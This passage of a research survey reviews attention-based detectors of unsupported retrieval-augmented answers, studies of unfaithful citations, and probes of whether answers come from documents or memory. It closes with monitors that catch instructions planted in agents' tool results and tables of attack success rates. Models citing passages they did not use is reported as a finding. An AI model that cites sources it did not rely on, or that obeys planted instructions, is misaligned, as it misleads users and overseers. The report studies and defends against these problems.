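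Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so each stretch of its answer yields 1,024 ratios, each averaged over the tokens in the stretch. A logistic regression multiplies each ratio by a coefficient, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the stretch is supported. AT2 also learns one coefficient per head, but from the effects of removing text.

Chuang and colleagues had Llama 2 7B summarize 1,000 news articles and answer the 2,655 Google questions from the 2023 *Lost in the Middle* tests. GPT-4o marked the unsupported parts of the output. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.853 on summaries after training on questions, and 0.820 on questions after training on summaries. An entailment model, which reads only the document and the output, reached 0.766 on summaries and 0.586 on questions.

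Those figures are for stretches whose start and end someone had already marked, but a live check has to work without such marks. When Chuang and colleagues cut the answers into windows of eight tokens instead, their detector scored about 0.66 in both directions, while the entailment model scored 0.571 and 0.618.

The coefficients also complicate the original hypothesis, because many of them are negative. For those heads, more attention to the prompt made the classifier more likely to predict a hallucination. In the test on summaries with marked stretches, the 100 heads with the most positive coefficients gave an AUROC of 0.754, the 100 with the most negative gave 0.744, and the 100 with the largest coefficients of either sign gave 0.828. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that the negative heads help keep the answer consistent with itself.

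### Scores for context and memory

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, combined attention with the content of the attended text, and added a second score that is meant to capture memory. For each head, they take the 10% of document tokens with the highest attention weights and compare them with the answer token:

```
external context score      =  cos( average final-layer vector of those document tokens,
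                                    final-layer vector of the answer token )

parametric knowledge score  =  JS( next-token probabilities before a feed-forward step,
                                   next-token probabilities after it )
```

The external context score is a cosine similarity, which is highest when two vectors point in the same direction. The parametric knowledge score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of probabilities, one from before a feed-forward network and one from after it. Sun and colleagues get probabilities partway through the model by applying its final matrix to the running representation at that layer, a technique called the logit lens. They reason that feed-forward networks store much of what a model learned in training, so a large change between the two sets suggests that the model is adding remembered content. The detector gives a higher hallucination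 score when the parametric knowledge score is high and the external context score is low.

The parametric knowledge score is a rough proxy because a feed-forward network also processes what attention has just brought in from the documents. *FACTUM* (2026), a study of citations that fail to support their claims, disputes that over-reliance on memory is enough to explain these failures.

Sun and colleagues tested their method on RAGTruth, a hand-labelled collection of answers, news summaries and texts written from structured data. In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher average external context score for supported responses than for unsupported ones. The better of two versions of the detector reached an AUROC of 0.746, compared with 0.729 for RAGAS, which has another language model compare the answer with the documents. On a second dataset, the lead over the best text-only judge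 was larger, 0.795 to 0.711.

Sun and colleagues conclude from their analysis of the errors that the copying heads sometimes fail to attend to the relevant text, but that more often the model loses the information after these heads have attended to it. If so, attention would be normal for many unsupported statements, and detectors that use only attention weights would have trouble detecting them. The external context score can catch some of these statements because it also compares content, but in those cases the comparison reveals the error and attention only selects what to compare.

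### New tasks

Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *AggTruth*, left out attention to the instructions and the question, and used only the weights on the supplied passage. They summarized these weights in four ways:

- the sum, which is the head's attention mass on the passage;
- the entropy, which reflects how widely the head spreads its attention;
- the similarity between a head's weights and those of the other heads in its layer;
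- the distance between a head's weights and the average for its layer.

Matys and colleagues describe each token by the attention weights from the step after the model chooses it, when the token is in the model's input. They use the later step because the weights at the moment of choice can't reflect which token the model chose, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues also noted.

The table shows AUROC for Llama 2 7B with eight-token windows. Each cell has two figures because each kind of task had two test sets.

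| Detector | Trained on questions, tested on summaries | Trained on summaries, tested on questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios, retrained | 0.643 and 0.681 | 0.523 and 0.521 |
| Attention mass on the passage | 0.670 and 0.710 | 0.724 and 0.660 |
| Internal vectors from layer 28 | 0.603 and 0.623 | 0.704 and 0.611 |

The lookback ratios performed close to chance when the detector moved from summaries to questions. Matys and colleagues suspect that counting attention to the instructions and the question makes the ratio sensitive to changes in the prompt. Attention mass on the passage held up much better, which is some evidence that it carries information of its own.

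It is less clear whether attention beat a detector that reads only the text. Matys and colleagues took their text-only figures, 0.530 and 0.649, from the earlier study instead of running a text-only model on their own answers. They call these figures state of the art, but the figures match those of a small entailment model that Chuang and colleagues trained themselves.

Geissler, Carella and colleagues calculated a separate lookback ratio for each retrieved chunk of text in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (May 2026). They tested this on Llama 3 8B with 13 question-answering datasets sorted into four groups. On new questions from the same group, the best AUROC was 0.77 for the chunk ratios and 0.82 for ratios over the whole prompt. On other groups, scores fell by up to 16%.

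To find out why the whole prompt worked better, Geissler and colleagues averaged the ratios over all chunks, still leaving out the instructions and the question. The best score stayed at 0.77, so the advantage came from attention to the instructions and the question. They suggest the classifier may have learned, for example, that finance questions more often get wrong answers. They recommend the chunk ratios despite the lower scores.

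This is good evidence that accuracy can come from something other than reading the documents. However, attention to the question may still be relevant. The question comes after the chunks in this set-up, so its tokens may already contain information from them, as *Read the Route* found in Qwen3-4B. Some of the accuracy that Geissler and colleagues gave up may therefore have reflected use of the documents.

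### New models

A detector tied to one model needs new labels for every new release. One way to avoid this is to have a small model read a larger model's answers. In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) calculated both of Sun and colleagues' scores on Qwen3-0.6B, using questions about company financial reports. For each sentence of an answer, they took the part of the report that each head attends to most and used a separate text-embedding model to measure how similar it is to the sentence. The table gives F1 scores for detecting answers that contain hallucinations.

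| Detector | Answers by Qwen3-0.6B | Answers by GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reading the text | 0.844 | 0.769 |
| RAGAS, reading the text | 0.777 | 0.762 |
| GPT-4.1, reading the text | 0.809 | 0.559 |
| Scores from inside Qwen3-0.6B | 0.747 | 0.754 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, reading the text | 0.315 | 0.448 |

This is a strong result for such a small model, although 37% of its alarms on GPT-4.1 mini's answers were false. But the second column can't measure how GPT-4.1 mini used the report, because the attention weights come from Qwen3-0.6B processing an answer that GPT-4.1 mini had already written. The detector probably works because some of the small model's heads attend to the matching part of the report when a sentence is supported. That would make it an efficient way to compare two texts.

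The explanation of the scores also did not fully hold across models. In Llama 2 7B, the heads whose external context scores best separated supported from unsupported answers tended to be copying heads, but Tan and colleagues found no such link in Qwen3-0.6B.

*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, October 2026) uses the attention of the model that wrote the answer but needs no labels from that model. This is difficult because heads in the same position can behave differently in different models. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B both have 32 layers of 32 heads, but when they processed the same hallucinated token, the lookback ratios of heads in matching positions had a correlation of only 0.04. If a classifier relies on head 13 in layer 30 of one model, its input from the other model comes from an unrelated head.

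LEMON therefore treats the attention maps as a graph, with tokens as nodes and attention weights as labels on the links between them. A neural network passes information along the links and applies the same rules to every head, so its output doesn't depend on the order of heads within a layer. The network also receives the probability the language model gave to each token it wrote.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LEMON on five models and tested it on a sixth, repeating this until each of the six had been the test model. These are the average AUROC scores on RAGTruth:

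| Detector | AUROC on unseen models |
|---|---|
| LEMON | 0.694 |
| LEMON without token probabilities | 0.656 |
| LEMON without attention, using only token probabilities | 0.645 |
| Token probabilities, simple score | 0.598 |
| Lookback ratios, after matching similar heads across models | 0.571 |
| Lookback ratios, unmatched | 0.515 |

Adding attention to the token probabilities raised the score from 0.645 to 0.694, so attention provides some information that the probabilities don't. It increases computing time by only 6 to 8% for Llama 2 13B. But 0.694 is far from reliable, and the comparison includes no detector that reads only the text. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) also describes the accuracy of earlier detectors based on internal representations as limited.

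### Swapping the documents

In *LUMINA*, Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) object that earlier studies linked detection scores to hallucination without checking that the scores reflect use of the documents. Their method works without attention weights. It keeps the answer fixed, replaces the retrieved documents with random ones, and measures how much the next-token probabilities change at each position. A large change means that the answer depends on the documents' content. A second score, for the use of memory, measures how late in the layers the model settles on its most likely next token.

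If the scores are valid, four predictions should hold. For example, the document score should be higher for answers written with documents than for answers written without them, and higher for summaries than for answers to questions. All four predictions held in all four models tested. This is better evidence of validity than a correlation with hallucination, but it concerns group averages, and a score can be right on average and still be wrong about many individual answers.

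On RAGTruth, LUMINA's AUROC ranged from 0.745 to 0.857 and was higher than ReDeEP's for three of the four models. The gap was much larger on HalluRAG, a set of questions answered from documents, where LUMINA scored 0.915 and ReDeEP 0.677 with Llama 2 7B. The average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, a simple measure of its uncertainty, did almost as well as LUMINA, at 0.910. With Llama 2 13B, the entropy measure scored only 0.783, while LUMINA scored 0.917.

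Yeh and colleagues examined 40 of LUMINA's errors on RAGTruth and attributed most of them to wrong labels and poor documents. But a detector that measured whether the model used the document would make errors even with perfect labels and documents, because the answers a document supports aren't always the ones the model used it to write.

### Supported answers and used documents

In the museum example, suppose the web page gives nine o'clock for Friday and six o'clock for Saturday.

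| | The answer depends on the page | The answer would be the same without the page |
|---|---|---|
| The page supports the answer | The model reads the Friday hours and answers "nine" | The model learned the closing time in training and answers "nine" |
| The page does not support the answer | The model reads the Saturday hours by mistake and answers "six" | The model ignores the page and answers "five" from outdated training text |

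The labels distinguish supported answers from unsupported ones, which are the two rows of this table. To tell whether the model used the page, we need to distinguish the columns, which are answers that depend on the page and answers that don't. Suppose that 80 of 100 answers are supported, and 60 of those depend on the page. The other 20 answers are unsupported, and 10 of those depend on the page.

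A perfect detector of support would have an AUROC of 1, but 20 of the 80 answers it passed would not have depended on the page. A perfect detector of use would flag 10 of the 20 unsupported answers and 20 of the 80 supported ones, which gives an AUROC of only 0.625. Scores around 0.65 are common in the studies above and could come from an excellent measure of use, a mediocre measure of support, or a mixture of the two.

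A "nine" read from the page and a "five" recalled from memory are the easiest answers to tell apart, because they differ both in whether the document supports them and in whether the model used the document. A detector that responds to either difference would succeed, so success on such cases doesn't show which one it responds to.

The two "nine" answers have the same label, so training does not reward the classifier for distinguishing them, even if attention differs between them. A detector that predicted every label correctly would pass both.

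The mistaken "six" is harder to detect than the "five". The model did attend to the page, perhaps as much as it would have for a correct answer, and summing attention over the whole page doesn't show which line the head attended to. The external context score may also be high, because the answer matches the word the head attended to. A detector would need some other sign of the error, such as attention spread over the hours for both days.

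Even if a detector flags both "six" and "five", it doesn't show whether the model misread the page or ignored it. An overseer would want to know which happened, because a clearer page might prevent misreading but would do little to stop the model from ignoring the page.

### What a trained classifier is evidence for

These detectors can work even when there is no document to use. In 2026, Bar-Shalom and colleagues applied LEMON, still trained on RAGTruth, to two datasets in which models answer questions entirely from memory. Its average AUROC was 0.677, almost the same as with documents, compared with 0.538 for token probabilities alone. Most of what LEMON learned from the attention maps therefore can't have been specific to retrieved documents.

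Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, adapted the lookback ratio to factual questions by measuring attention to the instructions, the question, the cue to answer and the answer so far. With Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier using these ratios distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an average accuracy of 73.7% over four datasets, compared with 75.4% for one using the model's internal vectors. When trained on three datasets and tested on the fourth, the attention classifier had F1 scores from 0.60 to 0.74. The attention patterns may reflect the model's uncertainty or the question's difficulty. Either could also help a detector find unsupported answers when documents are present.

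A trained classifier shows that attention weights contain information about whether an answer is right, but not why they do. A logistic regression with 1,024 inputs can pick up any regularity that predicts the label, including the subject of the question or the length of the answer. Matys and colleagues point out that a passage's share of attention falls as the model writes more, so if errors tend to come late in an answer, low attention will predict them even when it isn't the cause.

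Researchers can get better evidence about what attention does by changing it. Sun and colleagues found that adding noise to the attention scores of copying heads raised the loss on supported answers more than adding noise to those of other heads. This supports the view that copying heads help carry information from the documents, but the evidence would be just as strong if nobody had trained a detector.

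A detector can help choose better-supported text even if it responds to something that merely accompanies use of a document, rather than to the use itself. Chuang and colleagues had Llama 2 7B generate eight continuations at a time and kept the one their detector rated highest. The share of correct news summaries rose from 49.0% to 58.6%, about as much as with an entailment model trained on roughly 700 times as many examples.

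None of these studies recorded whether each labelled answer depended on the documents. A direct test would take only supported answers, remove the documents, and measure how much the model's probability of giving each answer falls. If the detector had given lower scores to answers whose probability hardly fell, it would be measuring use as well as support.

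## Was the answer read from the document or recalled from memory?

Any grounding check is hardest when the model already knows the answer that the document gives. In the museum example, the model answers "nine" whether it reads the closing time on the page, recalls it or does both, so comparing the answer with the page can't show where it came from.

Attention to the document may be high whether the model read the answer there or recalled it from memory, because some heads attend to text that matches what the model is writing. Heads in Qwen3-0.6B apparently attended to matching text even when GPT-4.1 mini had written the answers.

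Removing the document may not change the model's answer, because the model can still recall the fact from memory. When two passages contain the same fact, removing only one may also leave the answer unchanged. A researcher can remove both passages, but deleting a fact from the model's memory is harder.

Researchers can partly separate reading from memory by inventing facts that no model can have learned. *MemoReason* (2026) compares nine models on factual documents and fictitious counterparts. On one group of questions whose answers appear in the text, all nine did worse with the fictitious documents, six of them significantly. Memory therefore seems to help even when a model only has to copy the answer. The models may have recalled the answers to the factual questions, or memory may only have helped them find the right sentence.

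### Citation faithfulness

Many systems ask the model to cite its sources, but a citation alone doesn't show that the model used the document. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) calls a citation faithful if the document was among those retrieved, supports the claim and had a causal influence on it. The last two conditions are what this report calls support and dependence. If the model answers from memory and then attaches a document that happens to agree, the paper calls this post-rationalization. The reader sees the same text and citation in both cases.

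Wallat and colleagues reasoned that adding an irrelevant document should not change the citations if the answer stays the same. They tested this on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer trained to answer from documents:

1. Give the model a question and five passages, and record its answer and citations.
2. Take a short cited phrase from the answer and append it to a passage that the model did not cite for that phrase.
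3. Ask again, and check whether the model now cites the altered passage for the same phrase.

In one test, the model correctly answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky* and cited two passages. Wallat and colleagues then added his name to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage as well as the original two.

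| Passage that received the phrase | Tests | Phrase reappeared in the new answer | Model cited the altered passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passage | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Passage the model judged relevant but did not cite | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Passage the model cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The highest of these figures, 57%, is the share of planted phrases that attracted a citation in one of three variants, counting only tests in which the phrase reappeared. The paper's abstract states that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, and others often quote it that way, but the figure isn't the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

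The test also can't show that the answers came from memory. The passages that supported each answer were still in the input, so the model may have read the answer there and then added an unnecessary citation. The experiment does show that Command R+ often cites a passage just because it contains the right words.

Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the altered passages could have been real sources. In the 273 cases, the model produced the original phrase 57 times (21%) when given only the altered passage, and 111 times (41%) when given all the passages it had originally cited. In most cases, then, the altered passage was not enough on its own to produce the answer, but 41% is surprisingly low given that the model had cited these passages as its sources. Unfaithful citations in the original answers and unstable wording may each explain part of this.

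### A reproduction with a control

The first study did not measure how often the model would have cited the same passages without the planted phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added this control and subtracted it:

```
attributable rate  =  Pr(model cites the passage | phrase planted)
                    − Pr(model cites the passage | no phrase planted)
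```

Khan and Bhuyan used Qwen2.5 7B and required exactly one citation per sentence. For each sentence, they took four consecutive words from the model's answer and added them to another document. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. After they appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

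The control made a large difference for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. Without planting, the model cited all of these passages, because the researchers had selected ones it already cited. The 79 to 90% that it cited somewhere in its answer after planting therefore does not by itself show widespread post-rationalization. When the researchers counted only citations for the sentence in question, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

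For passages the model had not cited, the control is zero by design, because removing the planted words restores the original input and the model gives its original answer. The missing control therefore probably doesn't explain the 57%.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, mainly with rewards for correct final answers. The table shows the attributable rate for uncited passages, in percent. The first three datasets are based on Wikipedia and the last on other web pages.

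| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the original model's result on Wikipedia-based questions as about one unfaithful citation in seven. Across all three datasets, the figure is 145 of 1,123, closer to one in eight. Both figures are shares of planted phrases rather than of ordinary citations.

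The rates may be lower than in the first study partly because of the citation format. Command R+ cited three passages per statement on average, and adding another citation is a smaller change than dropping the only one. Khan and Bhuyan also counted every test, whether or not the phrase reappeared. Counting that way would lower the first study's 57% to 39%.

Reinforcement learning made no clear difference. Only one of the twelve comparisons with the original model was statistically significant, and in that one R-Search did 3.0 points worse. One would expect this if the reward never depends on the citation. The study could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, so it may have missed smaller improvements. The agents also couldn't search. Every model received the same five passages, in a format the agents had not been trained on, and Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of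 the QAMPARI questions. The agents' citations might be better or worse when they choose their own documents.

Khan and Bhuyan mention that citing the altered passage could also be an overly literal way of following the instructions, which were to answer only from the passages. After planting, the altered passage does contain the words of the claim. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits.

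### How a model decides to cite

If models cite by matching words, their internal calculations should show some trace of it. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for this trace in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that gives the answer and once with a similar sentence about something else. After the model's answer, they compared the logit of an opening bracket, which would begin a citation, with the logit of a full stop.

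They then copied internal vectors from one run into the other and calculated how much of the difference each copy restored:

```
score  =  ( D after copying − D with irrelevant document )
          / ( D with relevant document − D with irrelevant document )

D      =  logit of "[" − logit of "."
```

A score of 1 means that a single copied vector fully restores the preference for citing.

Copying the vector at the word "Uganda" in the question between runs could restore the citation or break it, even though the question is identical in both. The vector apparently records whether the same name has already appeared in the document. Many heads and feed-forward networks in the middle layers affect whether the model cites. Disrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, while no single head could restore more than about 30%.

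The vector at the answer word was not among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss had expected it to be, since a citation that reflects the answer's source should depend on how the model arrived at the answer. They conclude that the model may produce the citation by matching names, in a separate process from the one that produces the answer.

When van Dort and Heuss strengthened the important components by 20%, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed, with almost no effect on whether its answers were correct. This gives some support to the idea that citing and answering are at least partly separate processes. But van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't tell how far the two overlap.

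The experiment may also make name matching look more important than it is. The irrelevant sentences were about other subjects, so the name alone was enough to tell that they were irrelevant. A harder test would use a document about Uganda that doesn't give its capital. With several documents, the same intervention raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right ones only from 0.1% to 2.4%, so other steps must matter there.

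### Attention as a source of citations

If a model's written citations are unreliable, its attention weights might provide better ones. In *Citation Failure in LLMs*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) tested this on what they call citation failure, where a model answers correctly but doesn't cite all the evidence. For example, one document might identify Kinshasa as the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and another might report a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. A reader needs both to verify the date of the coup in the country's capital.

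They tested 18 models and counted only questions that each model answered correctly. When one document was enough, all but the smallest models cited it over 95% of the time. On questions that required a chain of two to four documents, GPT-5.2 cited 87.0% of the needed documents and Llama 3.1 8B cited 54.3%. Most models cited too few documents, most often leaving out those early in the chain, which don't contain the answer.

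Buchmann and Gurevych then scored each document by a weighted sum of three sources of information:

- the probability of the citation that the model itself wrote;
- the attention that the answer gives to the document, either averaged over all heads, averaged over query-focused heads, or weighted by AT2's coefficients;
- how well the document matches the question and the answer according to ordinary search methods.

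The tests of these scores covered six models and six datasets. The combination found better evidence than the written citations in all but one pairing of model and dataset. On questions about scientific papers and summaries of government reports, attention alone improved on the written citations by at least 10% on average. Attention alone did less well on yes-or-no answers and on documents from early in a chain, where search methods helped more because they also used the question.

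This is good evidence that attention can help readers find supporting text. It doesn't show whether the answer came from the document, because Buchmann and Gurevych wanted models to cite relevant documents even when the models could answer from memory. They call this corroborative attribution, as opposed to contributive attribution, which measures a document's effect on the output. They evaluated AT2 on corroborative attribution, although it was designed for contributive attribution.

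They also expected models to cite less well when the relevant information had probably been in their training data. On two datasets, the effect varied between models. On the questions with chains of documents, models cited better when they had probably seen the information before. A model that knows the answer may find it easier to recognise the documents that agree with it. In that case, models could cite more completely when they need the documents less.

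### Internal traces of documents seen in training

In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) looked for a trace of memory by comparing a model's internal vectors with and without a document in the input. For each selected layer, they reduced the comparison to one number:

```
shift  =  ( vector with the document − vector without it ) · direction
```

The direction is the one along which these differences vary most. A logistic regression then used the shifts from 10 to 23 layers to predict whether the document had been in the model's training data.

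The main test used 250 short Wikipedia passages per model. Passages from before March 2017 counted as seen, and those from after February 2018 counted as unseen. Across nine models, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. The best baselines that used only the probability of the document's text scored between 0.55 and 0.60, but they did not use the comparison with and without the document. In a separate comparison, scores based on attention flow averaged 0.82 and those based on the logit lens averaged 0.86, so other internal signals also separate the two groups.

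Yu and colleagues state that the result doesn't show where any single answer came from. The classifier predicts only whether recall was possible. A model can read an answer from a document that it also saw in training, and an unseen document may contain facts that the model learned elsewhere.

Even that may overstate the result, because the two groups also differ in age. Matching passages by topic changed the AUC by at most 0.06 in three models, but it doesn't remove differences between older and newer articles. On MIMIR, another Wikipedia dataset, the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.55, which is chance level. Yu and colleagues attribute this to differences in where the seen and unseen documents came from. But such differences would normally make the groups easier to separate, so the drop gives some reason to suspect that the main result partly reflects the articles' age.

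### Probes for the source of an answer

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, built examples in which only one source was available. They used three prompts to test whether a model could recall a name from a Wikipedia passage. They deleted the name from the passage if the model could recall it, so that it had to answer from memory, and otherwise left the name in, so that it had to read it. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal vectors as input, to tell the two situations apart. The table shows results for a linear probe, mostly using the first token the model generates.

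| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| New Wikipedia passages, first generated token | F1 of 0.91–0.92 |
| New Wikipedia passages, last token of the name | F1 of 0.94–0.96 |
| Control: classifiers that read only the passage's text | F1 of 0.65–0.67 |
| Questions without any passage | 96–99.6% attributed to memory |
| Unknown answer, given in the passage | 92–99.6% attributed to the passage |
| Passage contradicts memory | F1 of 0.77–0.81 |
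| Known answer, unrelated passage | 92% attributed to memory |
| Known answer, unrelated passage that contains the answer's words | 72.4% accuracy |
| Known answer, also given in the passage | 87.1% attributed to the passage |

The text-only control shows that wording alone predicts some of the labels, though far from all of them. The test with unrelated passages shows that the probe doesn't just detect whether a passage is present.

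The drop to 72.4% is more worrying. In training, the input always contained the answer when the model had to read it and never did when the model had to recall it. A probe could learn to detect whether the answer's words appear in the input, and the drop suggests that this one partly did. A more complex probe fell to 54.1%, close to guessing. Some of these apparent errors may be correct, though, because the answer's words might help the model answer even when they appear in an unrelated passage.

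The last row is the museum case, and Brink and colleagues interpret it as a sign that models overwhelmingly use the passage when both sources are available. The result rules out the possibility that the probe detects only whether the model knows the fact. But a probe that merely detected the answer's words in the input would give the same result, and we have no independent record of the true source to check the 87.1% against.

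The model made more mistakes when the probe attributed its answer to the wrong source. When a question required memory and the passage was misleading, answers attributed to the passage had an error rate up to about 70% higher. When a question required the passage, answers attributed to memory had an error rate about 30% higher. Many answers that the probe attributed to the right source were also wrong.

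### When both sources are enough

When either the document or memory would have been enough to produce the answer, the question of which one the model used may not have an answer. Theories of causation distinguish overdetermination, where both causes contribute and either would have been enough alone, from preemption, where one cause produces the effect and the other would have done so only if the first had been missing. The two can be hard to distinguish, and *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) discusses an example that a leading formal theory seems to misclassify.

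People who think there is a definite answer may point out that researchers can inspect every step of a language model's calculation. Suppose a head copies "nine" from the museum's page, and the parts of the model that could have recalled the closing time add nothing. Then the page was the source and memory was only a backup, even though removing the page wouldn't change the answer. A researcher could test this by removing the page's content while holding the parts that could recall the time at their original values. If the page was the source, the model would no longer answer "nine".

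The opposing argument is that both sources add to the same running representation. Suppose the page adds 4 to the logit of "nine", memory adds 3, and an increase of 2 is enough for "nine" to beat every alternative. Both contributed and each was enough, so there is no further fact about which one produced the answer. Giving the page four sevenths of the credit would describe its share without showing whether the answer depended on it. Brink and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, which found that remembered and supplied knowledge travel through largely separate attention circuits and coexist without one suppressing the other. That study concerned conflicts between the two, but if the same holds when they agree, many answers will have two sources. A probe that has to choose between "passage" and "memory" can then identify at most the larger contribution.

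Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that methods based on removal systematically miss causes that overdetermine an effect. Following the calculation one step at a time is also difficult, because dependence doesn't always carry over from one step to the next. In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

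The same can happen when a model takes notes. It reads the museum's page, writes down "nine" and answers from the note. A note with a different time would have changed the answer. But without the page, the model would have written no note and would have answered "nine" from memory.

So the question has a definite answer in some runs, while in others the answer is a matter of degree, and the output looks the same in both. Changing the page to eight o'clock doesn't settle the question because, as with two passages, it creates a conflict that wasn't there before. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) examines how the stated authority of a claim affects which source a model follows in such conflicts. A model might follow an official-looking page and ignore a forum post with the same text. The edit therefore shows whether the model would follow that page if the museum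 changed its hours, but not where the original "nine" came from.

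## Can attention-based checks help people oversee agents that retrieve documents?

Whether an answer came from a document or from memory matters more when the model also acts on it. Someone who oversees an agent that issues refunds would want to know:

- whether it acted on the policy it cites;
- whether it ignored a warning, such as a record that the customer had already received a refund;
- whether an instruction planted in an email or web page steered it.

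An overseer wants the agent's decision to depend on the policy but not on the planted instruction. Warnings are harder to judge, because an agent can weigh a warning properly and still go ahead, so the overseer needs to know whether a more serious one would have stopped it. Asking the agent about the warning doesn't settle this, since Liu and Liu's model could state a disclosed risk that no longer affected its advice. Citations don't settle whether the agent used the policy either, because the search agents that Khan and Bhuyan tested sometimes cited a passage just because it contained the right words.

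### From a document to an action

An agent's evidence often passes through several texts before it affects a decision. Here is how an agent might handle one complaint:

1. It searches the company's files and opens the refund policy, which rules out refunds after 30 days except for faulty goods.
2. It writes a note: "Refunds within 30 days only."
3. It looks up the order, which is 45 days old, and reads the customer's message, which says that the item arrived broken.
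4. The input gets too long, so the system replaces the earlier steps with a summary that keeps the note and drops the policy.
5. The agent refuses the refund and cites the policy.

At step 5, the policy is no longer in the input, so there is no attention weight on it to measure. A check would have to trace the refusal to the note, then use weights saved at step 2 to trace the note to the policy. Errors accumulate along the chain. If a check is right about each link 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a chain of four links right only 66% of the time.

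The mistake in this example is that the note left out the policy's exception for faulty goods. Even a perfect trace would miss this. It would correctly lead from the refusal back to the policy, so the agent would appear to have followed the policy. To find the omission, someone has to compare the note with the policy.

Some agents keep what they have read. Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* that tool results stay in an agent's input for the rest of the task, although usually only the steps that requested them need them. The policy would then still be available at step 5, but the agent might attend to its own shorter note instead. In that case, low attention to the policy would be normal and wouldn't indicate that the agent had ignored it.

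### Selecting text for a second model

Some tools for detecting planted instructions already use attention. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWatcher*, use it to find the text behind an action, which a second model then judges:

1. A language model reads the user's task, everything the agent has retrieved and the agent's action. For each retrieved token, the system averages the attention weights that the action's tokens give it, over all heads and layers.
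2. The system finds the ten-token window with the highest average and keeps it, together with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after. It does this three times, which selects at most 630 tokens.
3. A second model reads the selected text, the task, the action and a list of rules, and decides whether the text contains a planted instruction.

The wide margins are a sensible precaution. If the highest weight falls on the punctuation of a planted instruction, they keep its words too.

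Wang and colleagues tested this on long documents with added instructions and on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking and email where some tool results contain planted instructions. They also tried selecting the text in other ways and not selecting it. The table shows the success rate of one kind of attack, in percent.

| Text that the second model read | AgentDojo | Code | Government reports | HotpotQA | News |
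|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no monitor) | 22 | 32 | 86 | 13 | 81 |
| All retrieved text | 1 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Fixed segments with the highest average attention | 0 | 11 | 18 | 2 | 12 |
| Fixed segments with the highest AT2 scores | 1 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| AgentWatcher's windows | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 5 |

The second model provides most of the protection. On AgentDojo, it stopped almost every attack even when it read everything, so attention added little there. Selecting windows helped on code and HotpotQA. Selecting fixed segments by average attention did more harm than good on reports and news, which Wang and colleagues attribute to segment boundaries that cut planted instructions in two.

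A single check takes 8.2 seconds, and Wang and colleagues advise running it only before risky actions. With the monitor, the agent completed 71% of its ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 73% without it.

### Planted instructions in long tool results

Attention Tracker, which Hung and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses attention weights alone to make the decision. It assumes that a planted instruction draws attention away from the user's task. For each head, it measures attention from the last token of the input:

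```
focus score(h)  =  mass on the user's task
                   / ( mass on the user's task + mass on the retrieved data )
```

The method uses a set of artificial examples to select attention heads whose focus score drops clearly during an attack. It then averages their scores and raises an alarm if the average is below a threshold. Hung and colleagues reported that heads selected once this way would work on other data.

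Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested that claim on agents. They also tested an alternative that uses every attention head, weighting each by how well its focus score separates attacked from clean examples. The table shows AUROC, averaged over five models with up to 9 billion parameters.

| Test data | Attention Tracker, artificial examples | Attention Tracker, same kind of data | All heads weighted, same kind of data |
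|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompts | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Simulated email assistant | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool use) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

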